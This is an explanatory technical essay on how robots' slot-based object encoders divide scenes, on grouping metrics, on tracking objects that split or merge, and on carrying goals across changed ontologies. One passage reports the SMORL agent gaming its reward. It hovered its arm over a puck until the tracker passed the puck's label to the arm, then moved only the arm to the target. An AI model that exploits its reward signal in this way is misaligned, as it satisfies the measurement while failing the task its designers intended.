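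SpelkeBench avoids the problem by leaving out everything its source dataset labels as "stuff", such as sky and ground, because these regions lack the cohesion of objects. It also leaves out sinks and large fixtures, which people rarely move. These limits are reasonable for a benchmark about movable things, but a kitchen robot would still get goals about rice. "Put half the rice in the bowl" refers to an amount, and no way of dividing the heap into objects provides that amount. A system could instead measure how much rice is in the bowl, and then the goal would need a slot for the bowl but none for the rice.

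## Measuring and correcting the grouping

A person can check an encoder's grouping before giving the robot any goals. The usual check compares the encoder's regions with masks that label each object's pixels. A simulator produces these masks automatically, but someone has to draw them for images of a real table.

### Two scores for a small image

Suppose an image is two pixels high and eight wide. The red cube covers columns 3 and 4, the green cube covers columns 5 and 6, and the other eight pixels show the table. The encoder gives the green cube one slot and the table another, but it splits the red cube, putting column 3 in one slot and column 4 in a different one.

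The foreground adjusted Rand index, or FG-ARI, considers every pair of pixels that belong to objects and ignores the background. Two pixels of the same cube should share a slot, and two pixels of different cubes should not. In a simpler notation than Dittadi and colleagues use, the formula is

FG-ARI = (S − E) / ((A + B)/2 − E), where E = A × B / (number of pairs)

A is the number of pixel pairs that lie within one labelled object, B is the number that lie within one slot, and S is the number that do both. E is the average value S would have if pixels were assigned at random to slots of the same sizes. Random grouping therefore scores 0 on average, and perfect grouping scores 1.

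The eight cube pixels form 28 pairs. Each cube contains 6 pairs, so A is 12. The slots on the cubes hold 2, 2 and 4 pixels, so B = 1 + 1 + 6 = 8. Each of those pairs lies within a single cube, so S is also 8. E is 12 × 8 / 28, or 3.43, and FG-ARI is (8 − 3.43) / (10 − 3.43) = 0.70.

Mean best overlap, or mBO, finds the best-fitting slot mask for each object and averages the fits:

mBO = (1/K) Σ_k max_j |G_k ∩ P_j| / |G_k ∪ P_j|

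G_k is the labelled mask of object k, P_j is the mask of slot j, and K is the number of objects. The fraction is the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one covers. The best slot for the red cube covers 2 of the cube's 4 pixels and no others, so the fit is 0.5. The green cube's fit is 1, so mBO, the mean of the two fits, is 0.75.

*Adaptive Slot Attention* (Fan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) also reports precision and recall over pairs. Precision, S/B, is the fraction of pairs in the same slot that belong together. Recall, S/A, is the fraction of pairs belonging together that are in the same slot. The table gives all four measures for different ways of grouping the small image.

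| Grouping | FG-ARI | mBO | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One slot for each cube and one for the table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Red cube split into two slots | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Both cubes in one slot, table in another | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Left half of the image in one slot, right half in another | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Merging lowers precision and splitting lowers recall, so we can tell from these two scores which kind of error occurred, but not from FG-ARI alone. The example shows that FG-ARI does penalise splitting, although Dittadi and colleagues write that it does not.

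Papers also define mBO differently. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) averages over the labelled objects, as above. *Improved Object-Centric Diffusion Learning with Registers and Contrastive Alignment* (2026) describes mBO as an average over the predicted masks. Under the second definition, with the red cube split, the three slots on the cubes would average 0.67, or 0.50 if the table's slot is counted too.

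For video, *TSA* (2026) computes FG-ARI over the pixels of all frames together, so the score also depends on whether each slot represents the same object in every frame. If two slots swap cubes between two frames, each frame alone scores 1, but the two-frame clip scores −0.07.

### What the scores leave out

Cutting the image in half gives a perfect FG-ARI because the two cubes happen to lie in different halves. The left slot's mask is centred at column 2.5, while the red cube is centred at 3.5, so a gripper that aimed at the mask's centre would reach the cube's left edge. If the cube moved to columns 1 and 2, neither FG-ARI nor the mask's centre would change. The lower mBO reflects this error because it counts the table pixels that the slot wrongly covers.

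In OGBench-Cube, Nazirjonov and colleagues found that SlotContrast put the arm and its shadow in one slot. A shadow on the table normally counts as background, so this error would not lower FG-ARI either.

Errors on small objects are also hard to detect from these scores. Suppose an arm covers 1,000 pixels, a box 400 and a red cube 20, and the encoder puts the cube in the box's slot. A goal about the cube then has no slot to refer to, but FG-ARI is still 0.98 because the cube contributes so few pixel pairs. mBO falls to 0.67 because it gives each object equal weight, but even that could be mistaken for slightly loose outlines. Reporting the best overlap separately for every object that a goal may mention would reveal the problem, since the cube's overlap is only 0.05.

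mBO has the opposite weakness with surplus masks. It looks only for the best mask per object, so an encoder that returns the right mask for the cube along with a dozen fragments loses nothing.

Dittadi and colleagues compared the scores across their 200 encoders (counting repeated training runs). The scores ranked the designs differently. FG-ARI agreed best with how accurately their small network read object properties from the slots. A score with the same formula as mBO agreed with this accuracy on only some sets of images. Dittadi and colleagues recommend FG-ARI for choosing an encoder when labelled masks are available.

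### Whether better scores bring better planning

Nazirjonov and colleagues tested whether the scores predict a robot's success. They saved SlotContrast at several stages of training, so that its grouping ranged from poor to good. They then trained a world model of the same design on each version and used the same planner throughout. In PushT, where random actions succeed 2% of the time, success rose almost linearly with both scores, computed over whole videos (correlation 0.96 for FG-ARI and 0.94 for mBO). The gains levelled off once the scores were high.

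The versions compared were all the same encoder at different stages of training. The later ones had cleaner masks, but their slots probably also recorded position and angle better, which could have contributed to the higher success. The result therefore supports using the scores to judge when an encoder has trained enough, though it is weaker evidence for using them to choose between designs.

In OGBench-Cube, the scores started high and success levelled off early. Nazirjonov and colleagues explain that the large arm dominates both scores while the small cube contributes little. Based on the formulas, this explanation fits FG-ARI better than mBO, which counts the cube as much as any other labelled object. The task also makes differences in success hard to detect. An attempt succeeds if the cube ends within 4 centimetres of its target, wherever the arm ends up, so random actions already succeed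 48% of the time. The model with fully trained slots reached 72.7%, only about 25 points above chance.

### Success that hides a bad grouping

Causal-JEPA, the world model that Nazirjonov and colleagues built on, had planned well in PushT despite VideoSAUR's poor slots. It received the agent's own position as an extra input (proprioception). It was also trained with masking, which hid one or two of the four slots and required the model to predict them from the others, so that it would learn how objects affect each other. The table shows success in PushT with and without these two aids.

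| Encoder | Agent's position given | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7% | 72.0% | 34.0% |
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7% | 52.0% | 49.3% |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3% | 85.3% | 83.3% |

SlotContrast alone did as well as VideoSAUR did with some slots hidden and the agent's position given to the model. Giving the position alone didn't help VideoSAUR, and hiding slots alone made both encoders worse. Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that combining the two lets the model rely on the agent's position as a shortcut instead of learning how the objects it sees interact.

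A success rate of 85% doesn't show whether the encoder found the objects, because extra inputs such as the agent's own position may have made up for poor slots. This may not matter in PushT, which has only one block. But with a red and a green block on the table, the agent's position would not indicate which block the goal refers to, so the extra inputs could not make up for a slot that mixes the two. It is worth also running the system without them, and a drop of ten points is a reason to look at the masks.

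### Checking the slots directly

Mask scores measure which pixels a slot covers, but a goal also depends on what the slot contains. Dittadi and colleagues checked the contents by training their small network on the slots of 10,000 images and testing it on 2,000 others. They paired its predictions with the true objects by Hungarian matching and compared the results with the best constant guess, since always answering "red" is right half the time if half the cubes are red.

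This test catches merging better than splitting. If two cubes share a slot, the test has to match one of them to a leftover slot, such as the table's, and the prediction for that cube will be little better than a guess. If a cube is split between two slots, one slot is matched to the cube and predicts the right colour, and the other goes unused.

Deleting a slot shows whether it contains anything besides its object. If the slot for a red cube is deleted, the decoder should redraw the same scene without the cube. A slot can be deleted by removing its mask and rescaling the other masks to sum to one. Fan and colleagues found that setting the slot's numbers to zero doesn't work, because the decoder still draws a mask for a slot of zeros.

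One can also move a slot to another scene. In *CTRL-O*, Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues (2025) took the slot for a bench from one photograph and the slot for a pizza from another, and generated a picture of that pizza on that bench. For the cubes, replacing the red cube's slot with one from another image should change only the red cube.

The last check is whether the goal selects the right slot. Didolkar and colleagues measure this with Binding Hits, the percentage of cases in which a slot meant for a particular object lands on that object. The score applies only to encoders that start a slot from a description, but one can check any agent by recording which slot it matches to "red cube" and comparing that slot's mask with the labelled cube. Doing this before the arm moves separates errors in selecting the object from errors in manipulating it.

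### Starting slots from a description

SAVi lets a user set the starting values of slots with points, boxes or masks. CTRL-O, which builds on DINOSAUR, extends this to text descriptions and tests it on ordinary photographs. A language model turns each description into a vector, which the encoder adds to the starting value of one slot. Slots without a description cover the rest of the scene.

Adding the description was not enough, because the training did not reward slots for using it. Didolkar and colleagues therefore also gave the description to the decoder and added a contrastive loss. The loss averages the image features that a slot attends to, weighted by the slot's attention, and pulls the result towards the slot's own description and away from the others. It uses the image features instead of the slot itself because the slot already contains the description and would match it whatever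 the image showed.

| Where the description enters | Binding Hits | FG-ARI | mBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting slots | 8.1 | 34.5 | 22.4 |
| Starting slots and decoder | 10.1 | 43.8 | 25.8 |
| Starting slots and contrastive loss | 56.3 | 44.8 | 27.3 |
| Starting slots, decoder and contrastive loss | 61.3 | 47.5 | 27.2 |
| Starting slots, with training on labelled masks | 71.2 | 69.8 | 35.4 |

FG-ARI and mBO are nearly the same for the two versions, but a slot given a description binds to the right object about 10% of the time in the version with the decoder and 56% in the one with the contrastive loss. These mask scores therefore barely distinguish an encoder that follows the goal's words from one that mostly ignores them.

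Even the full method misses about four times in ten. The descriptions in this test included the coordinates of each object's centre, because a photograph may show several objects of one category. A robot that has to find the red cube would not have those coordinates. When Didolkar and colleagues trained on longer phrases, the encoder could divide one photograph at different levels, giving a slot to a skier, to the skier's trousers or to the bag on the skier's back. They show this only in example images, because that dataset has no masks to score against. Such an encoder could in principle give one user a slot for a jar and another a slot for its lid.

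STORM, by Chapin and colleagues, adapts the method to robots. It replaces CTRL-O's language model, which has about 7 billion parameters, with a text encoder of about 300 million. With the smaller encoder, the slots could collapse, with one slot covering everything or all slots covering the image alike. A penalty on uneven use of the slots counters this:

penalty = 1 + (Σ_k P_k log P_k) / log K

P_k is the share of the image that slot k covers, and K is the number of slots. The penalty is 0 if four slots each cover a quarter of the image and 1 if one slot covers everything. A perfect grouping still gets a penalty of 0.32 if a table covers 70% of the image and three objects cover 10% each. The penalty therefore slightly favours regions of equal size, which works against small cubes, but its weight in the training loss is only 0.1.

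STORM's FG-ARI on a standard set of photographs was 44.1, compared with 47.5 for CTRL-O and 40.3 for DINOSAUR. The earlier tests with changed scenes, where STORM did better than DINOSAUR, are stronger evidence for control.

For a goal such as "red cube left of green cube", STORM's language tool has to pass on the full phrases "red cube" and "green cube". If it passes on only "cube" for both objects, their slots start with identical values and cannot separate. Two red cubes would still need something else to distinguish them, such as a point on the table.

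### Letting the number of slots vary

Descriptions settle which objects get slots but not how many slots the rest of the scene needs. In the earlier test with distractors, adding slots helped in cluttered scenes and hurt in plain ones. Fan and colleagues let the number depend on the image. Their encoder, AdaSlot, starts with more slots than it should need, and a small network decides for each slot whether to keep it. The training loss adds a fixed cost λ for every slot kept:

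L = reconstruction error + λ × (expected number of slots kept)

Without a penalty for keeping slots, the encoder would keep all of them, because more slots almost always improve the reconstruction. Fan and colleagues compared AdaSlot with DINOSAUR on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with up to ten objects.

| Encoder | FG-ARI | mBO | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR, 3 slots | 43.0 | 10.8 | 61.4 | 79.1 |
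| DINOSAUR, 6 slots | 73.2 | 33.9 | 83.1 | 85.0 |
| DINOSAUR, 11 slots | 66.4 | 34.7 | 88.4 | 71.3 |
| AdaSlot, up to 11 slots | 75.6 | 35.6 | 84.6 | 86.7 |

DINOSAUR merged objects when given three slots and split them when given eleven. AdaSlot mostly avoided both errors, but it was only slightly better than DINOSAUR with six slots. Its advantage is that nobody has to find the right number of slots by trial, which would require labelled images.

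AdaSlot's penalty of λ per slot has a drawback for goals about small objects. A slot is worth keeping only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than λ, and a small cube contributes little to that error. AdaSlot may therefore drop the slot the goal needs, and the overall scores would hardly change.

*Reconstruction-Guided Slot Curriculum* (2026) reduces splitting by starting training with few slots and adding more after 10% and 25% of the steps. On long YouTube videos, this raised FG-ARI from SlotContrast's 38.0 to 44.8. mBO rose from 33.7 to 35.5, which is within the spread between runs. Both metrics score only masks, so they do not show whether a robot would act better.

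### Using a segmenter instead

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, argue that segmenters trained on labelled masks have largely solved the problem of dividing an image into objects. On MOVi-E, which has 11 to 23 objects per scene, the best slot encoder they compared scored 71.1 on FG-ARI and 29.9 on mBO. The original Segment Anything scored 84.7 and 69.7. HQES, a segmenter trained on only 151,000 images, scored 87.2 and 63.8.

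The segmenters lead by a wide margin on mBO, but mBO does not penalise surplus masks, and SAM 2 produced many fragments that matched no movable object on SpelkeBench. The segmenters' lead is smaller on FG-ARI, which does penalise fragments.

Choosing the right mask was harder. Rubinstein and colleagues used HQES to cut each object out of photographs with misleading backgrounds, placed it on grey and gave one cutout to a classifier. On one set of these photographs, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time when given the whole image. When a rule chose the cutout on which several classifiers were most certain, accuracy fell to 88.6%. When they used the correct answer to choose the cutout, it rose to 95.2%. Since the masks were the same both times, the choice of mask decided whether cutting out objects helped or hurt. A robot with perfect masks would also have to find the one that "red cube"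 refers to.

The poor results with Segment Anything in the earlier robot tests seem to contradict this favourable picture, but one of those studies is weak evidence about the quality of the masks. In it, Chapin and colleagues gave the policy only the appearance of each masked object. A red cube on the left and the same cube on the right would then produce nearly the same slot, so the policy would have little information about where to reach.

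Although the STORM study supplied the centre of each mask, the segmenter version still did worse in familiar MetaWorld scenes than STORM's own slots without positions. Chapin and colleagues suggest that the DINOv2 features inside the masks needed tuning to the task, though unstable masks may also have contributed. The results therefore count against this combination of segmenter, features and policy, but don't show whether masks can serve as slots in general.

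A simulator could be used to separate these explanations by giving the same policy perfect masks while keeping the features and coordinates unchanged. If the success rate recovered, the segmenter's masks would be the problem, and a tracker such as SAM 3 might help. If it did not, better masks would make little difference, and the features or the policy would need to change.

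## When objects merge, split or trade identities during a task

Even with perfect masks in every frame, an agent still has to identify which object in the current frame is the one its goal referred to earlier. Zadaianchuk and colleagues had this problem while developing SMORL, their agent for pushing pucks. Before they matched pucks by appearance, they relied on tracking by their encoder, SCALOR, which labels each object it discovers and keeps that label from frame to frame. The reward was the negative distance between the target and whatever had the chosen puck's label.

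The agent learned to hold the arm exactly above the puck until the puck's label passed to the arm. It then moved the arm to the target and earned the reward, leaving the puck behind. If the puck is at 40 centimetres and its target is at 10, pushing it there raises the reward from −30 to 0. Once the arm has the puck's label, moving the arm there raises the reward by the same amount and is easier, because the agent controls the arm directly.

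SCALOR assumes that two objects cannot be in the same place. This holds on the table, but in the image an arm above a puck covers the same pixels as the puck. Such overlaps are accidental and brief in an ordinary recording, but an agent whose reward depends on an object's label has a reason to seek them out.

Matching by appearance removes this trick, since an arm doesn't look like a puck. But the pucks in these experiments had different colours, and the rule would not work for two identical ones. Suppose two identical red pucks are at 40 and 15 centimetres, and the target is at 10. Noise alone would determine which puck looks more like the goal, so the reward could jump between −30 and −5 while nothing moves. Hindsight replay finds the puck by the same rule, so it could record one puck as having reached the other's position.

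A tracker could combine the two methods by following positions and checking appearance when objects overlap. This would have kept the label off the arm, and it would distinguish identical pucks as long as they stayed apart in the image. If one passed behind the other, the tracker could not tell which was which from position or appearance.

### Objects out of sight

SMORL's reward treats a hidden puck as missing and gives a fixed penalty. *SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) instead keeps slots for objects that the camera cannot see. Its robot has to expose an object at the back of a cluttered shelf or bring one to the front. Each slot has seven numbers: three for the object's centre, three for its size, and one for the probability that the object exists.

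The visible objects get their slots from up to five camera views. Another 16 slots start from learned values and represent objects that may be hidden. A transformer lets all the slots exchange information, so the visible objects can influence where the encoder places the hidden ones. Training uses the simulator's record of what is behind the front row to match hidden slots to real objects, and pushes the existence probability of unmatched slots towards zero.

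To plan, a language model suggests which objects to shift left, right or back, or pull forward. A tree search then tries the suggestions in a world model, which moves the slots but never changes an object's size or probability of existing. Suppose a hidden object's probability of existing is 0.6, and the robot pulls away the box in front of it. If the camera would detect a real object there 90% of the time but detects nothing, the probability should fall to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4), or about 0.13. In the world model it stays at 0.6 until the robot takes new images and the encoder rebuilds the slots.

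Raj and Xiao tested SCOUT on simulated shelves with 8 to 16 objects.

| Method | Success with the first images only | Success with new images after every action |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 80.8% | 86.3% |
| SCOUT's planner with another world model, ParticleFormer | 72.8% | 82.3% |
| π0.5 | 55.5% | 63.2% |
| Long-VLA | 52.3% | 64.0% |

The ParticleFormer version used the same hidden slots, so its lower score is evidence for SCOUT's world model and not for the slots. The last two methods are vision-language-action models without such slots, but Raj and Xiao had to convert the models' continuous movements into SCOUT's four actions, which may have put the models at a disadvantage.

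Replacing the encoder's first reconstruction with the true positions and sizes raised success from 80.8% to 87.8%. The encoder found only 72.6% of the hidden objects. Taking new images after every action recovered most of the roughly seven points lost to reconstruction errors, but increased the time per attempt from 10.4 to 24.2 seconds. On a real robot, SCOUT succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

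### Criteria of identity

SCOUT's world model cannot add or remove objects, so each object keeps its identity throughout a plan. When objects can break, merge or change their appearance, a system needs a criterion of identity, a rule for deciding whether a later thing is the same as an earlier one. The rule could be that an unbroken path through space connects the two, that they are the same kind of thing (both cups, for example), or that they are made of the same matter. These rules usually agree, but not in the following cases.

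| Event | Continuous path | Same kind | Same matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone paints the red cube blue | The same | The same cube, but no longer a red one | The same, apart from the paint |
| Someone swaps the red cube for a lookalike behind a screen | Different | The same | Different |
| The handle breaks off a cup | Both pieces continue the cup's path | The body is still a cup, but the handle is not | The same only if both pieces count |

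The right rule depends on the goal. "Red cube left of green cube" specifies its objects by kind, so the lookalike will do, but after the repainting there is no red cube on the table. If the user had pointed at the cube and said "put that one on the left", only the original cube would do, even repainted. For "put the cup on the shelf", most people would accept the body alone, but someone who plans to glue the cup back together needs the handle too.

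The swap also shows that a robot may have a clear criterion for identity but not enough evidence to apply it. If a red cube goes behind a screen and a red cube comes out, the camera records the same images whether or not someone swapped the first cube for an identical one. The robot has to guess, and it usually treats them as the same cube.

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, studied a case where the images do contain evidence of two objects. Infants watched one toy, such as a duck, come out from one side of a screen and go back, and then a different toy, such as a ball, do the same on the other side. The screen was then removed to show either one or two toys. Adults expect two, because a duck does not turn into a ball. Twelve-month-olds looked longer than expected at a single toy, which suggests that they expected two as well. Ten-month-olds looked at the two outcomes much like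 infants who had not seen the toys come out. But they did expect two if they had first seen both toys at once, one on each side of the screen.

The younger infants thus counted two objects when they saw them in two places at the same time, but a difference in kind was not enough. Their failure to look longer is weaker evidence than longer looking would have been, since they may have noticed the difference without using it in this task. SCALOR made a similar error when it passed a puck's label to an arm, relying on location even though the kind of object had changed.

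### Cutting and joining dough

A robot that must make two flat rounds from one lump of dough has more objects in its goal than on the table. *Planning with Spatial and Temporal Abstraction from Point Clouds* (Lin, Qi and colleagues, 2022) varies the number of slots with the number of pieces. A depth camera measures points on the dough, and a clustering rule groups points that lie close together. A network then turns each group into a slot with a code for its shape and the position of its centre. The goal is another set of points, grouped the same way.

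The robot can cut, push and roll. Cutting takes one piece and leaves two, while pushing and rolling leave the number unchanged. The planner keeps only those sequences of skills that end with the number of pieces in the goal:

Σ_h (M_h − N_h) = N_goal − N_now

Here N_h is the number of pieces that step h takes in, and M_h is the number it leaves. Getting from one lump to three pieces takes exactly two cuts. The planner chooses which piece each skill acts on, and the slots of the other pieces stay unchanged. It scores a plan by how closely the predicted final pieces match the goal pieces under the best one-to-one pairing. Either half of a cut lump can therefore fill either place in the goal, which is sensible for dough because the halves are interchangeable.

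Each training demonstration showed one skill on one piece of dough. In simulation, the robot then succeeded in every attempt at cutting a lump in two, moving one piece and flattening it. With two pieces to cut off, move and flatten, it succeeded in 40% of attempts, even though Lin and colleagues specified the order of the skills. A version that represented the whole scene as a single vector failed at both tasks. All the reported success rates are multiples of 20%, which suggests about five attempts per task. In tests with a real robot, hand-written controllers and kinetic sand instead of dough, the planner closed 80% to 85% of the distance to the goal, while a person closed 86% to 91%.

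This distance, the Earth Mover's Distance, measures how far the points would have to move to form the goal shape, and it is a poor measure of whether a cut has happened. Suppose the goal is a 10-centimetre roll cut into two halves with a 1-millimetre gap between them. An uncut roll in the right place is half a millimetre off on average, while two correct halves lying 5 centimetres to the side are 50 millimetres off. By this score, the uncut roll is a hundred times closer to the goal. Lin and colleagues' rule about the number of pieces excludes plans that leave the roll uncut, but their final score would not reveal a failed cut.

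Grouping by distance can also fail, because the halves of a cut roll may still touch. *DoughNet* (Bauer, Xu and Song, 2024) therefore counts two lumps as merged if they would stay together when pulled, and one lump as split if pulling would separate its parts. Bauer and colleagues check this in a simulator by giving the parts different velocities and then measuring the distance between them. The check would ruin real dough, so they train a network on the simulated results to predict the shape and number of pieces after each step of a squeeze.

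They compared this network with a variant that predicted the shapes but counted the pieces by distance. Both predicted the overall shape about equally well at the end of the simulated squeezes, with overlaps of 84.1% and 83.3%, but the full network gave the right number of pieces in 92.3% of scenes and the variant in 68.7%. This difference comes almost entirely from the counting method, so Lin and colleagues' clustering would probably make similar mistakes wherever pieces touch.

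In DoughNet, a goal is a shape whose pieces are told apart by colour, and it does not matter which piece has which colour. The planner predicts the results of 64 squeezes with different tools, positions and angles, keeps the eight squeezes whose results are most similar to the goal, and repeats this ten times. It compares results using the network's internal codes, which reflect both shape and number of pieces, so unlike Lin and colleagues' planner, it does not require the number to match. On a real robot, it could recreate goals that people had made by pinching modelling clay with their fingers. But the network covers only single squeezes of one material, and it sometimes predicts a split too late or misses it.

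The pulling test does not identify stable objects in a liquid, because any part of the water in a jug can separate from the rest. When someone pours the water into a glass, the same matter ends up there, but no piece of it stays intact. A goal about water, like one about the heap of rice, has to specify an amount in a container.

Wang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *TopoCut*, score cutting by the shape of each piece, wherever it lies. Their simulator represents the material as particles and records which piece each particle belongs to, so it identifies pieces by their matter. To compare a piece with a goal shape, the method links each point to its neighbours, more strongly if they are close, and computes the eigenvalues of the matrix

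L = D − W

where W contains the strengths of the links and D the total for each point. Three points in a row, with links of strength 1 between neighbours, have eigenvalues 0, 1 and 3. These stay the same if the row moves or turns. If it bends so far that the ends also link, they become 0, 3 and 3. The closer the eigenvalues of the piece are to those of the goal shape, the higher the reward.

In one demonstration, a person made three correct cuts and then a deliberately wrong one. The Earth Mover's Distance and two other measures based on position kept improving after the wrong cut, while Wang and colleagues' reward dropped sharply. When a correct cut replaced the wrong one, the reward continued to rise. This is only one sequence of cuts, but it fits the example of the uncut roll. Because the reward ignores position, it cannot express a goal such as "two slices on the plate".

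### Parts that separate and rejoin

A robot that takes apart a coffee pot has to keep track of each part because the parts, unlike pieces of dough, are not interchangeable. *Tracking and Understanding Object Transformations* (2025) explains that trackers such as SAM 2 fail at this because they rely on an object's appearance, which changes, and assume that the object stays in one connected piece. The paper's method, TubeletGraph, tracks everything in the scene and starts a new track when a region appears that no track covers. It then determines whether the new region came from the original object and records the change in a graph.

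Joining is harder to detect this way, because no new region appears when two parts become one. *Tracking Objects Through Assembly and Decomposition* (Lam, Sun and Hariharan, 2026) addresses this by also running the video backwards, so that a joining looks like a split. Its system, ATLAS, got the time, objects and description right for 36.1% of the 302 splits and joinings in 97 test videos, compared with 16.2% for TubeletGraph run in both directions. GPT-4.1, a language model that can process images, timed the events better than ATLAS. But when SAM 3 located the objects GPT-4.1 described, the combination got only 11.3% of the events fully right, so knowing what happened was not enough to identify the objects involved. Because ATLAS needs the rest of the video to run it backwards, it suits recorded demonstrations better than a robot in the middle of a task.

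Gardenal, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Taking Apart and Putting Together*, look for changes in each frame as it arrives. Their system, TIPO, has to distinguish an object that has split from one that is partly hidden. If a hand covers the middle of a pen, the tracker's mask divides into two regions, just as it would if the pen had snapped. TIPO chooses a point in each region and asks a segmenter for the object at that point. If the pen is whole, each answer should cover both regions, and if it has snapped, only one. TIPO then scores each way of grouping the regions:

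score = product over groups of (inner overlap) × (1 − outer overlap)

The inner overlap is the share of the group that an answer covers, on average. The outer overlap is the share of the regions outside the group that the answers cover. The scores for two regions of equal size are as follows.

| What happened | Score for one pen | Score for two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| A hand covers the middle | 1 | 0 |
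| The pen has snapped | 0.5 | 1 |

A language model then checks the best-scoring grouping against the image. Unlike the infants in Spelke's rod experiments, TIPO can join the two ends of a pen that isn't moving, because the segmenter has learned what whole objects look like. It may fail for unfamiliar objects.

On 50 videos with 256 splits and joinings, TIPO scored 44.7 on a measure that combines how many changes it found with how many of its reports were right. TubeletGraph scored 12.5, partly because it cannot detect joinings. On videos with only splits, the gap was smaller, 39.8 to 25.6. TIPO still missed about half the changes and processed only about two frames a second. Mask overlap barely reflects missed changes. The plain SAM 3 tracker, which records no changes, had an average overlap of 87.9% with the labelled masks, compared with 91.4% for TIPO using the same tracker.

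When objects split or join, TIPO gives the resulting objects new labels and links them to the old ones in a graph. If the handle breaks off a cup, the graph links the cup to both the body and the handle. An agent with the goal "put the cup on the shelf" can follow the links to find the candidates, but it still needs a rule for deciding which one counts as the cup. If someone glues the handle back on, the mended cup gets another new label, so an agent looking for the original label will not find the cup unless it follows the links.

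## Carrying an old goal over to a new division of the scene

A stored goal can also stop fitting a scene when the scene itself has not changed. Suppose a robot stores the goal "red cube left of green cube" as a test over one encoder's slots. If its builder retrains the encoder, raises the number of slots, or switches to a design that divides objects into parts, the red cube may share a slot with the green one, take up three slots, or have a single slot whose numbers mean something different. The stored test may then match no slot, or several.

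Training an encoder further can improve a robot's policy. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026), a policy with a frozen DINOv2 encoder succeeded in 77.2% of attempts on LIBERO, compared with 97.0% when the encoder and policy were trained together. That encoder had no slots, but the same kind of training would also change the numbers a slot encoder produces, so any goal stored in the old numbers would need translating.

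### Translating values between two models

The general method comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). An agent has an old model of its surroundings, O₀, and its programmers have assigned a value to each of the model's states. The agent then adopts a more accurate model, O₁, whose states have no values yet. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states an agent uses to describe the world.

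Both models have a finite number of states and use the same motor commands and observations. For each command x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of each next state given each current state. A matrix A gives the probability of each observation in each state.

The method looks for a map φ that turns each new state y into a probability distribution over old states s. The value of a new state is then an average of old values:

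U₁(y) = Σ_s φ(s | y) U₀(s)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones, and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. For example, one can translate a new state into old states, use the old model to predict what a command does, and translate the prediction back. The result should agree with the new model's own prediction. The two models should also predict similar observations. This gives four conditions:

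T₁ˣ ≈ ψ T₀ˣ φ and T₀ˣ ≈ φ T₁ˣ ψ, for every command x

A₁ ≈ A₀ φ and A₀ ≈ A₁ ψ

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far each approximation is from its target. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is Σ p log(p/q), which is zero when the two agree. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise the sum of all these divergences. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the observation terms that the sizes of the matrices rule out, so the conditions above follow its description in words.)

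### A corridor with one more square

De Blanc's example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five squares.

A simple search from random starting values found several different solutions, and de Blanc reports the best of ten runs. That solution maps each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, the second square to the old second, and the fourth to the old third. The middle square maps to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. The right end therefore has a value of 1 and every other square has a value of 0, as one would expect.

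The averaging matters more when a goal can be met to different degrees. If the old squares had values of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would have 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the agent would still gain from every step to the right.

Using the two maps to translate an old square into the new model and back shows how much the translation loses. An end square always comes back as itself, and either of the two middle squares does so with probability about 85%.

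The map preserves how the agent moves and what it sees, but the user may have set the goal for another reason. Suppose the user wanted the agent at the right end because a light switch is three steps from the left wall. The agent should then stand on the fourth of the five squares, but the map sends it to the fifth. De Blanc mentions the fourth square as a less plausible answer. The two models don't contain the information needed to tell which reason the user had.

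De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it is not practical for large models. If each of three cubes can stand on any of 100 squares, a model has a million arrangements, and a map between two models of that size has a trillion entries. The method also needs further work to handle continuous positions and time steps of different lengths. It assumes that observations and commands stay fixed, which suits a robot whose encoder has changed but whose camera and arm have not.

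In a forum discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader argued that the choice of ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms "seems doomed or at least highly premature". Another objected that the paper does not explain why it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. The method partly answers this second objection by summing the divergences in both directions between the models. The corridor example supports the first objection, since the reason for the goal lay outside both models.

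De Blanc expects a good map to exist because both models describe the same reality. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) offers some supporting evidence. It studied world models built on different frozen encoders and found that they grew more alike later in training, even in settings where each moved further from its own encoder. It attributes this to a shared structure that is well suited to predicting how scenes change. Such a structure makes a map easier to find, but it may not contain everything a goal depends on.

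### Two cubes become one slot

Suppose the goal is to have the red cube at 0 centimetres and the green cube at 10. The old encoder gave each cube its own slot, but the new one gives the pair a single slot that records only the position of their centre. Each cube can stand only at 0, 5 or 10 centimetres, and both can be at 5 if one is on top of the other.

| Red cube | Green cube | Value under the old encoder | Centre in the new slot | Value through the map |
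|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

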